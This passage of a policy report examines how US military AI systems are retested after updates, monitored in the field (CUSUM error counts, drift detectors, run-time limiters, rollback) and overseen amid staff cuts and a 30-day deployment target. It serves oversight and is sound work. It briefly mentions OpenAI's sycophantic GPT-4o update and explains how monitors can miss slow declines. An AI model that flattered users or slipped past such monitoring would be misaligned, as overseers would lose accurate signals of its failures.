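Testers might have good reasons to allow the one-point margin. They cannot measure accuracy exactly, and an update may be worth a small loss of accuracy if it makes the recogniser faster or harder to deceive.

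Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021). They borrowed the name "bio-creep" from drug research, where a company sometimes has to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the original.

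Feng and colleagues simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of an algorithm, and an automatic rule that accepts or rejects them. Under simple rules that did not guarantee an error rate, bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates, happened regularly. They then designed rules that limit how many bad versions are approved over the whole series, partly by comparing each proposal with earlier approved versions as well as the latest. These rules controlled bad approvals and still accepted most of the useful updates. But the guarantees assume that the population and the source of data stay constant, which is seldom true in a war.

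Comparing each update with the original version also makes a gradual decline much easier to detect. Suppose the testers have 300 photographs and reject an update only if it is significantly worse at the 5 per cent level. If two successive versions differ on 5 per cent of the photographs and the newer one is truly one point worse, the testers have only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting the loss, so most such updates would be accepted. After ten such updates, the recogniser is ten points worse than the original. If the latest version and the original differ on 18 per cent of the photographs, the same test has a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting that loss.

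The original is not always the right standard, however. Suppose the first update raises accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent and every later one loses a point. If the testers could measure accuracy exactly, a one-point margin would give these limits:

| Testers compare each update with | Lowest accuracy that can pass |
|---|---|
| The previous version | No limit |
| The first approved version | 89% |
| The best version approved so far | 93% |

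Comparing a new version with the best earlier one protects improvements that units rely on. But the highest past score is probably partly luck. If ten versions are all truly 90 per cent accurate, and testers try each on its own 1,000 photographs, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. An equally good eleventh version would then usually fail. Testers can avoid this by running the old version and the new one on the same fresh photographs.

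If conditions have changed since the first test, testers need to test the old version again alongside the new one. A first version that scored 90 per cent in its operational test may score only 78 per cent in this winter's snow. A new version that scores 84 per cent in the same snow is better, even though its score is six points below the original 90. It may still miss a requirement of 85 per cent, so the testers need a fixed minimum as well as a comparison. If the new version misses the minimum but beats the one already in use, commanders may sensibly field it for now and order a fuller test of whether the system should stay in service.

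To repeat the comparison years later, testers need a working copy of the old version, with its software and suitable hardware. The government can maintain one if it has the model's parameters. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, testers can't repeat the comparison after the vendor retires the model, unless the contract guarantees continued access.

An average can change little even when performance falls sharply on a small group, such as missile launchers. The testers should therefore also set a separate margin for each group that a unit must not miss, and keep enough photographs of that group to measure a decline.

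Rules for both medical devices and weapons already contain parts of this remedy. When Congress authorised advance change plans for medical devices, it allowed a later device to claim equivalence only to the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Under Directive 3000.09, the baseline for a modified weapon is likewise the version that senior officials approved. On paper, small changes are therefore judged by their combined effect. But someone has to assess that effect, and the service that wants the changes must also submit the weapon for review.

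### Who should write the triggers

Small differences in a trigger can have large effects. Suppose the recogniser's developers send a new version every month, and the testers run it and the approved version on the same 1,000 photographs. A measured fall beyond some limit triggers an operational test. If the new version is equally accurate but gives different results on 5 per cent of the photographs, any measured fall is a false alarm. If it is truly three points worse and differs on 7 per cent, the trigger ought to work. The chances are roughly as follows:

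| A test follows if accuracy falls by | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms in 12 updates | Chance of catching a true three-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 47% | 5 or 6 | Over 99% |
| More than 1 point | 7% | About 1 | 99% |
| More than 2 points | 0.2% | Almost none | 87% |
| More than 3 points | Almost 0 | Almost none | 48% |

A limit of three points would miss a three-point loss about half the time, even though it sounds only slightly looser than a limit of two. A programme manager who had to pay for each operational test could choose the three-point limit in good faith and never learn about the losses it missed.

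Manual 5000.101 lets the programme write the triggers for retesting, and there is a case for this. The programme's engineers know which parts of the system depend on each other, and its manager has to find the money and keep the system useful. Testers are blamed for missing faults but seldom for delaying improvements. If they wrote the triggers, they might set the limit at zero and demand five or six unnecessary operational tests a year.

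The programme's interest in a loose trigger for retesting seems the greater danger, because a test that was never run leaves no result for anyone to question, while everyone in the unit notices a late update. Senator Roth's 1983 argument about the people whose reputations depend on a weapon applies equally to the decision to retest it.

The developers could describe the changes they expect to make and what each might affect. The operational test agency would then choose the comparison version, the groups of cases and the limits, and publish the expected rate of false alarms so that the programme could object if it was unreasonable. For systems on its oversight list, the Pentagon test office would approve the triggers together with the monitoring plan. Both sides would have to settle this before the first update, when neither yet knows which version will fail.

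Some triggers for a new test should not depend on a score, because scoring the recogniser on stored photographs does not detect a new use for it or a change in how often crews check its answers. The unit will probably know about such changes before the programme or the testers do, so the rules should also let the unit ask for a new test.

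## Monitoring, run-time limits and rollback in the field

A retest trigger works only if somebody finds out that the system has started making more mistakes. In the field, this requires the system to log what it did, somebody to learn what the right answer was, and somebody to notice that errors are becoming more common and tell a person with the authority to act. Some safeguards skip most of these steps by overriding the AI automatically, but they suit only some of its tasks.

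### From a photograph to a decision

Suppose the drone's image recogniser labels a vehicle hostile. A useful log would contain the photograph, the label, the time, place and weather, and whether the crew accepted the label. It would also identify the recogniser's exact version, because otherwise nobody could check whether a run of errors began with an update.

Retrieving the log can be difficult. May Casterline, who co-chaired the National Academies' study of Air Force testing, told Federal News Network that military AI often collects its data in parts of the world where units cannot easily upload it to a central location, as a commercial company might. The drone could store its photographs and send only short summaries until it lands. But if the drone never returns, its photographs are lost, and those may be from the flights on which the recogniser did worst.

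Somebody then has to find out what the vehicle really was. A patrol may inspect the wreck, or an analyst may identify the vehicle from better pictures a week later. The analyst compares the answer with the label and updates a running count of errors, preferably kept separately for each type of vehicle and weather.

If errors rise, the unit's commander needs to know within minutes so as to stop relying on the recogniser that day. The programme office can wait a few days, since its engineers have to look for the cause anyway. The operational test agency needs the same error figures to decide whether to test again.

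Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to enable "timely detection of data drift" and support the monitoring of fielded systems, for example through automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual does not specify who orders a rollback. SERC's *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (2025), a checklist from a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, lists similar measures for developers, including activity logs, a procedure for deciding when to retrain, and a way for users to report errors.

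The manual also requires testers to consider how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They could test the whole process on a range by loading a version with a known fault, without telling the crew, and timing how long it takes someone to restrict the system.

### Counting errors

The most direct detectors count wrong answers. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for checking factory output. It keeps a score that rises with each wrong answer and falls with each right one, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

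Suppose the recogniser got 10 per cent of its labels wrong in the operational test, and the testers want an alarm if the rate doubles to 20 per cent. Each checked label changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the higher rate:

- for a wrong label, add ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.693
- for a right label, add ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

The score never goes below zero, so a long run of good results cannot hide a later decline. About six correct labels cancel one wrong one. The testers set the threshold at ln 1000 (about 6.91), which ten errors in a row would just exceed.

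While the error rate stays at 10 per cent, the score tends to fall back to zero. At 20 per cent, it rises on average by

0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118 ≈ 0.0444 per checked label,

so it takes about 6.91 / 0.0444, or roughly 155 labelled cases, to reach the threshold. The floor at zero shortens the true average slightly, to about 140.

A threshold of ln 1000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 labelled cases before a false alarm. In this example the average is about 37,000, so the testers could lower the threshold to ln 100. That would cut the estimated delay from 155 cases to 104 and still give only about one false alarm in 3,700 cases.

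### When right answers are scarce

The delay is 155 cases for which the correct label is known, and a unit in combat may learn the correct label for very few vehicles. If the recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles a day, a rise in its error rate from 10% to 20% adds 100 wrong labels a day until somebody acts.

| Right answers the unit learns | Average time to an alarm | Extra wrong labels by then |
|---|---|---|
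| 100 a day | 1.6 days | 160 |
| 20 a day | 8 days | 780 |
| 2 a day | 78 days | 7,800 |
| 2 a week | About 18 months | 54,000 |

If every answer also arrives two weeks late, each delay grows by 14 days and each total by 1,400 labels. A unit that learns two answers a day gets only about 60 in a month. If the developers send a new version every month and the count restarts with each one, most versions with a doubled error rate would be replaced before the alarm went off.

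A fast campaign can also end before the detector raises an alarm. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing that the 2026 campaign against Iran reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Suppose a recogniser had labelled every target, and analysts had later confirmed the true identity of one in a hundred. They would have confirmed three or four targets a day, and the detector would have needed about 45 days to raise an alarm, a week longer than those 38 days.

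The vehicles whose true identity a unit learns may also be a misleading sample. Troops are more likely to inspect a vehicle they have hit than one the recogniser called harmless. If the recogniser starts calling missile launchers harmless, troops are less likely to discover those errors, and the count of known errors may not rise.

The crew's corrections provide far more data than confirmed answers, but their number depends on the crew's habits. Suppose the crew checks every label and catches three quarters of the errors in the labels it checks. At a 10 per cent error rate, it corrects 7.5 labels in every 100. If the error rate doubles but the crew has become confident and checks only half the labels, the log still shows 7.5 corrections in every 100.

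A better method is to choose a few labels at random each day and find out what those vehicles were, whatever the recogniser called them. Checking twenty a day would cut the delay to about eight days. But each check might need another flight or an analyst's time, which a commander under attack would probably rather use for something else.

### Comparing inputs with the tested range

A detector can also check whether photographs from the field still resemble those in the test, without needing the right answers. The simplest version compares recorded conditions such as weather, height and time of day. A more general version uses the recogniser's internal calculations to convert each photograph into a list of numbers, then measures how far that list is from the nearest list for a test photograph. Testers might set a cut-off that only 1 per cent of test photographs exceed. If 5 per cent of photographs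 from the field exceed it, conditions have probably changed.

This can be much faster than counting errors. Suppose snowy scenes made up 20 per cent of the test photographs and make up 60 per cent after the unit moves north. A cumulative sum designed for that change, with the original threshold of ln 1000, would raise an alarm after about 18 photographs. However, 18 photographs taken one after another may all show the same snowy hillside. The testers would do better to count one photograph from each flight, in which case the alarm would take about 18 flights.

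The alarm shows only that conditions have changed. A new lens might make every photograph look unusual without causing any errors. The detector would also miss some changes that do cause errors. If an ally took delivery of the enemy's type of armoured carrier, the system could misidentify the ally's vehicles, but the photographs would look the same as before. Only confirmed answers, or a message from headquarters about the delivery, would reveal the problem.

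Software can make similar checks on each photograph before anyone uses the label. In its guidebook for developmental testers, the Department of Defense suggests checking whether the input or the output is outside the range seen during training and testing, and whether a very small change to the input would change the answer. The software could send a label that fails these checks to a person.

### Run-time limits

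A run-time limit is a separate, simpler mechanism that overrides the AI when it leaves a set safe range, without waiting for errors to accumulate. The software tests several times a second whether the AI's next action is acceptable. If it is not, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly takes over.

Height is the easiest example. Suppose an AI pilot is diving a drone at speed v. The override needs t seconds to react and can then slow the descent at a rate a. The drone will lose this much height before it levels out:

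v × t + v² / 2a.

A drone diving at 40 metres a second that takes half a second to react, then accelerates upward at 20 metres per second squared, loses 20 + 40 = 60 metres of height before it stops descending. An override that acts at 100 metres leaves 40 metres to spare. The override needs only the drone's height and speed, not the reason the AI pilot dived, so the calculation stays the same after the developers retrain the AI.

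*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies the same idea to keep an aircraft from hitting other aircraft or crossing boundaries set on a map. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a backup controller took over, and adjusts the commands before that path stops being safe. The method has a mathematical proof, but it assumes that the equations describe the aircraft accurately. The researchers therefore also tested the method in a more detailed simulation, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a modified F-16.

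If the run-time limiter stays the same when developers change the AI, testers can examine the limiter once in great depth and repeat less of their work for each new version. They still need to do some retesting, because a new model may reach the limits in ways the old one never did.

The limiter also adds things to test. The guidebook tells testers to verify that it can recognise in real time when to distrust the AI, that control passes quickly and reliably to the backup and back, and that the backup can carry out the mission adequately. They also have to look for harmful interactions between the parts, such as a drone near its height limit switching rapidly between its two controllers.

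### The X-62A flights

The best-known trial of changing AI under fixed safety arrangements used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate how other aircraft fly. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the trial as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme. In early December 2022, developers loaded their AI pilots into the aircraft at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California and flew them several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

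DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, said the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That is nearly 5,000 lines a flight, but line count is a poor measure of how much the AI pilots' behaviour changed, since a learned model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters.

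Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take control. The aircraft also has safety trips, which switch off the experimental software when the aircraft passes a set limit. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called the design of these trips key to faster testing. His team could change an AI pilot using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

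The team also increased the difficulty gradually. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for the first time. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements, according to The Washington Times (2024). AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reported that the safety pilots never had to take over.

These flights are good evidence that a team can replace an AI pilot repeatedly without repeating the full safety approval each time. If the safety arrangements stayed the same throughout, 21 flights without a takeover put an upper bound of about 13 per cent on the share of flights that would need one. The flights are far weaker evidence about any single version, and almost none about any version that flew only once, since one flight without a takeover only lowers the bound to 95 per cent.

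The flights did not show that the AI pilots were effective in combat. Neither DARPA nor the laboratory disclosed who won the dogfights. In an earlier simulation, an AI pilot had beaten a human in all five matches, but its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air combat. An operational test would need most of these, along with typical crews instead of test pilots.

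A good safety record is also weak evidence that a limiter works if the AI seldom approaches its limits. In later, more direct tests between 9 and 20 September 2024, human pilots flew the X-62A and deliberately tried to exceed the limits set by a limiter called Guardrails. It passed all 14 test points, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). But an AI pilot may push an aircraft towards its limits in different ways from a human pilot.

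Experimenters usually add other safeguards in case the limiter fails. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examined a plan for a neural network to fly one aircraft in formation with another. The limiter would prevent a collision, the aircraft's own safety trips would act as a second limiter, and the plan left enough space between the aircraft for a human pilot to recover. An armed drone in combat might lack both that space and an onboard pilot.

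### Why limits work less well for recognition and advice

A run-time limit on flight works because instruments can measure height and speed independently of the AI, engineers know where the danger begins, and there is a safe alternative, such as levelling out. Target recognition usually lacks all three. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is hostile, and if one did, a drone would use it instead of the recogniser.

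Ordinary software can still stop a drone from attacking outside a set area or within 500 metres of a hospital on a protected list. But it will not protect a hospital missing from the list, or a friendly vehicle inside the permitted area.

The safe alternative is also less clear. Holding fire protects an ambulance but may leave the unit exposed to a real missile launcher. Passing doubtful photographs to a person is often better, but it can create a lot of work. If 600 of the recogniser's 1,000 photographs a day show snow and the software passes them all on, a person spending 30 seconds on each will need five hours a day. The guidebook therefore tells testers to check attention, fatigue and response time when the backup is a human.

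Advice to commanders is even harder to check at run time. If a language model ranks 100 targets, software can check that each has valid coordinates and is not on a protected list, but not whether the seventh target should have been first, because that depends on the commander's aims and on intelligence that may be wrong. Run-time limits on this kind of AI can prevent some forbidden results, but judging whether its advice is good requires testing and monitoring.

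### Going back to an earlier version

If an update has made the recogniser worse, the quickest remedy is often to restore the previous version. OpenAI took about a day to replace its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, even though it controlled all the servers. If ten of a unit's forty vehicles were out of contact, the unit would be using two versions for a while. Storing the last approved version on each vehicle would let a crew switch back without a connection.

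Rollback does not help if field conditions rather than the update caused the decline in performance, so the programme should first compare both versions on recent photographs. The old version may also be incompatible with a new radio, or contain a security fault that the update fixed.

Switching back automatically after an alarm would save time, but the enemy could exploit it. If enemy crews learned that unusual photographs made the drone fall back to a weaker version or a more cautious mode, they could cover their vehicles in strange materials to trigger the switch. It seems safer to let the unit's commander restrict or switch off the system immediately, and to let the programme restore any version the testers have already approved for present conditions.

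With a commercial model, the earlier version may no longer be available. By September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). If a replacement turned out to be worse at some task, the department would have to reverse that decision to go back to Claude.

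### Monitoring in the American armed forces

In 2023 the National Academies endorsed an earlier national commission's call for the services to monitor AI systems while they operate. There is still little public evidence of how well the services do this. There seem to be no published figures on how often detectors have raised alarms about fielded military systems, or how long the responses took.

The best recent evidence is a small survey in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system or project each. Seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks.

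GAO warned that the ten cases do not represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The respondents answered in the summer of 2025, and some plans may have changed since. The seven positive answers show only an intention to monitor, and monitoring a system's outputs may not reveal which of them are correct.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps responded that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. Both problems make monitoring hardest for the systems that need it most, such as a commercial language model that ranks targets on a classified network.

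The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also left responsibility unclear. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it called for reliable and controllable AI but did not name an office responsible for this or direct any money to it.

### Who should hold the records

The vendor is best able to find the cause of a fault because its engineers know the model. But it wants to keep the contract, and if it held the only copy of the logs, it would be reporting on its own product. It might also train later versions on the photographs, which would spoil them as test cases.

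The programme office has to pay for repairs and needs the records to plan them, but a rising error rate could embarrass it or lead to an expensive retest. The unit knows most about the weather, the enemy and how its crews use the system, but its officers are busy and the logs record their own mistakes. An operational test agency has less reason to hide bad results, though it learns nothing unless the others send it data.

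Congress may require vendors to share more information. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours. They would also have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material.

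The bill would help with sudden failures. It would help less with a slow rise in wrong labels. A company might reasonably consider that rise immaterial, or might never see it because the unit, not the company, learns which labels were correct.

A sensible arrangement would be for the unit to keep the original logs and send a complete copy to the operational test agency, over a secure link or on a disk after each mission. The unit's commander would get alerts first. The agency would calculate error rates and pass selected failures to the programme and the vendor for repair. It would hold back a random share of the confirmed cases for its independent test set, although this would leave developers with less data for retraining.

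Crews would still have to record what happened. F-35 pilots have often failed to report resets of their aircraft's mission systems, even without a clear reason to hide them. A crew that had accepted a wrong label and fired on the vehicle would have a much stronger reason to leave the error out of the record. The agency would probably get fuller records if commanders could not use them to discipline crews for honest mistakes.

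## Whether the US test offices have the people, authority and time

Keeping secret test cases, setting retest triggers and analysing logs from the field would give operational testers more work. The Pentagon test office would have to oversee much of it, but in May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut about half its staff. Eight months later he set a 30-day target for getting new commercial AI models to the armed forces.

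### The cut of May 2025

Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025 reduced the office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times, he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field the best weapons quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The salaries of 48 people could account for only a small part of that, so most had to come from elsewhere, such as the contractor support that Hegseth ended within seven days.

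He also put the office's senior executives on leave and replaced its acting Director, Raymond O'Toole, with Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official. Quade was still acting Director when he signed DOT&E's annual report, issued in March 2026. By then the office had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed Director.

In June 2026 GAO reported how many civilian posts the office had before and after the order:

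| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross give a higher starting count in a letter published in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cite GAO for a fall from 126 civilian posts to 30. The higher and lower starting counts may cover different posts.

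The cyber team has almost recovered, but the land team has about a quarter of its former posts. The office also closed a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That directorate was probably best placed to write rules for testing generative AI, which the office's AI manual still excludes.

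### Fewer programmes on the oversight list

The office's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts were one reason, but some programmes had also finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed its oversight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* gives the example of the GBU-57, a very large bomb that the Air Force had already used in combat in 2025.

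The remaining staff still have more to do than before the order. The office had about three programmes for each civilian post then, nearly six just after the order and just under four in January 2026. These averages include administrators, so the number of programmes for each person who assesses weapons is higher.

Those assessors, known as action officers, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons could reach units with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in a larger office, and GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed because of the cuts. GAO also found that the reorganisation had simplified some of the office's processes.

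Other effects are easier to verify. Ending contractor support cut off access to the test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the database. The office also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Losing access to data is especially serious for AI, because testers who compare each version with earlier ones need the old results, and a model that developers retrain every month could go through two versions in two months.

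The office also lost standing within the Pentagon. Its deputy directors had held a civilian rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped them in dealing with the services' weapons buyers. The office gave their duties to lower-ranking action officers, who had no authority to supervise staff. By mid-2026 the Director was trying to turn the action officers' positions into senior supervisory posts.

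In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway that Congress created in 2015 for building prototypes and fielding equipment quickly. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. Action officers feared that the services might use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The office can oversee such programmes, as it does these 15, but the law does not explicitly require it to. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

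### The case for fewer overseers

In November 2025, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave its reasons for reducing oversight. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more "actual testers". The Pentagon test office would concentrate on the most critical programmes, and the military departments would oversee most of the others. The department would also invest in ranges, simulation and common standards for test data, so that one service could more easily use another's results.

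Hegseth gave the broader argument in a speech that month: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon with known faults may protect soldiers better than one that is still going through reviews. The Senate Appropriations Committee shares part of this concern. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the "lagging pace" of buying innovative technology among the weaknesses that recent military operations exposed.

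The F-35 programme supports the department's view of where testing is delayed. It lacked properly equipped aircraft and an up-to-date simulator, which more reviewers in Washington would not have supplied. But the strategy sets no target for the number of new testers, and Warren and Norcross suggest that the services have been reducing their testing capacity too. If so, the department is moving work to organisations that also have fewer people.

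Moving oversight to the services also weakens its independence, because their test agencies belong to the same organisations that want the weapons. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff wanted a testing group in the Secretary's office for this reason. The November strategy also moves approvals on the middle-tier pathway down to the lowest permissible level and replaces regular advisory boards with a digital system that flags programmes in trouble. Without testing, that system can automatically report a late delivery but not a weakness in combat.

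### The 30-day target

Hegseth set the 30-day target in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to have their latest models ready to deploy within 30 days of public release. Meeting this target was to be a main criterion for choosing models. He wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old" and that it must be able to support rapid updates at every level.

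He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials.

Hegseth asked for arrangements that make deployment within 30 days possible, but he did not order every unit to use every new model for every task. A headquarters could let its staff write routine reports with the new model while keeping an older, tested version for ranking targets. However, the strategy gives officials little reason to wait, because they must report how quickly they deploy AI, and the department will base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on missions.

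Usage is a poor measure of whether a system works. A crew that has stopped checking a model's answers may use the model more than a crew that still checks them. OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the company withdrew it within days of release.

Deadlines have not guaranteed speed either. The strategy started seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop AI agents for battle management, and gave them six months to produce a first demonstration. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

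### Which test requirements the board can waive

Hegseth gave the board authority over all "non-statutory requirements" and listed no exceptions for testing. On that reading, the main requirements divide as follows:

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic operational test before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production | Section 4171 | No |
| Director's approval of the plan for that test | Section 4171 | No |
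| Live-fire test, including after some upgrades | Section 4172 | No, though the Secretary can in limited cases |
| Director's access to records and reports to Congress | Section 139 | No |
| Independent test set, and testers' access to training data | Manual 5000.101 | Yes |
| Monitoring plan and retest triggers | Manual 5000.101 | Yes |
| Tests and senior reviews of autonomous weapons after changes | Directive 3000.09 | Yes |
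| Early involvement of operational testers | Pentagon policy | Yes |

The statutory requirements would have protected the test of the Sergeant York, but they offer much less protection for tests of a changing AI model, because they mostly apply to major programmes and to the decision to begin full production. A language model that the Pentagon uses through a vendor's service has no low-rate production batch and may not belong to a major programme, so the law may never require an operational test of it. Even if the model is part of a new aircraft, section 4171 does not require another test when developers replace the model after the production decision.

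The board can therefore waive almost all the rules that would make testers look at a second version. There seems to be no public list of its waivers, so it is unclear whether it has waived any of the rules for operational testing. Kane and Chaudhry criticise much of the Pentagon's approach, but think the non-statutory barriers it has removed were "long overdue for removal". Some waivers may have ended duplicate paperwork without reducing testing.

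The board's place in the organisation is a bigger concern than its existence. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also supervises developmental testing and, since August 2025, the Chief Digital and AI Office. The same official is therefore responsible for speeding up AI adoption, checking AI during development and overseeing the board that can waive the checks. The Director of the Pentagon test office is outside this chain of command but has no clear right to block a waiver of department policy.

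Congress could require the board to publish each waiver or to get the Director's agreement before waiving a test requirement. Either change would preserve most of the speed, since the board meets only once a month.

### What testers can do in 30 days

Most of the steps in an operational test have taken far longer than 30 days:

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a contractor's data and models | Air Force programmes | Sometimes an extra year |
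| Taking new software from first developmental flight to release | Two F-35 releases | 13 months each |
| Matching a simulator to new software | F-35 release 30R08 | More than two years |
| Analysing the data | Tests in the 1990s | Sometimes only two months |
| Getting results to the Secretary after the test | Sergeant York | About two months |

Most of these examples involve large weapons, whereas testing software at a headquarters doesn't require aircraft or a missile range. But even the rushed analysis in the fourth row took twice as long as the January strategy allows in total.

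Automated testing is much faster, as Project Maven showed. Within 30 days, testers could run a new model on thousands of stored cases and count the negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Watching people use the model is harder to speed up.

A test agency could run a useful test of a language model in 30 days, but only if almost all the preparation were complete before the model arrived. Suppose the agency kept a standing team for such tests, with the contracts signed, the scenarios written and people ready to play the enemy. If a headquarters staff could work through three realistic planning exercises a day, it would finish 30 in ten working days. Thirty days usually include about 21 working days, leaving 11 to install the model, analyse the results and write a short report. If all 30 exercises succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would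 be about 9.5 per cent.

The team would run out of time, however. Eight companies can now supply models to the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. If each released a new model every three months, there would be 32 a year. Ten days of exercises for each model would take 320 working days, and a year has only about 250. The agency would need at least two teams, or would have to choose which models to test with people. It would also have to change the headquarters staff regularly, because officers who tested a new model every two weeks would no longer be typical users.

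Testers would have more time if they could begin before a model's public release. The June 2026 presidential order on model access provides for up to 30 days of government access before release. If the department's testers could use that access, they would have up to 60 days without any change to Hegseth's target. But a company may change its model during those weeks, so the testers would have to check that the released version was the one they had tested.

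### Who is responsible for testing AI

NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also to carry out "rigorous" testing and evaluation. The White House wrote that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept fielding it.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the published text sets no such deadline. The one-month deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy. The memorandum called for speed in general terms and gave agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they could adopt new models quickly.

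The memorandum assigns the job of setting standard test methods to the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. It does not mention the Pentagon test office. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about protecting computer systems but has less experience judging whether a tired crew can use one in combat. Its methods could therefore test well for theft and tampering but poorly for the problems that operational testers look for.

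The memorandum also proposes a test range for AI in national security, which could give testers a permanent place to try new versions. Agencies had 90 days to include it in a plan for computing facilities, but the range depends on funding from Congress.

Within the department, the Chief Digital and AI Office is mainly responsible for both spreading AI and making sure people use it responsibly. Its Responsible AI Division has the task of building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring (GAO, October 2026). By February the division had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a restructuring.

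The department also has a council where its parts can discuss problems with responsible AI. EconoTimes reported that the council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and that even after it resumed it had no charter setting out its duties. Officials in four parts of the department said that working together could have helped with problems they had during the gap. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

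GAO's survey of ten AI projects asked about requirements as well as monitoring, and four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Three of the ten projects involved weapons for recognising targets or seeing through camouflage, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

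The survey does not show that any of these systems performed badly, since a recogniser could be accurate even if its requirements omitted the department's principles. But testers usually judge a system against its requirements, so they can more easily overlook a fault when a requirement is missing.

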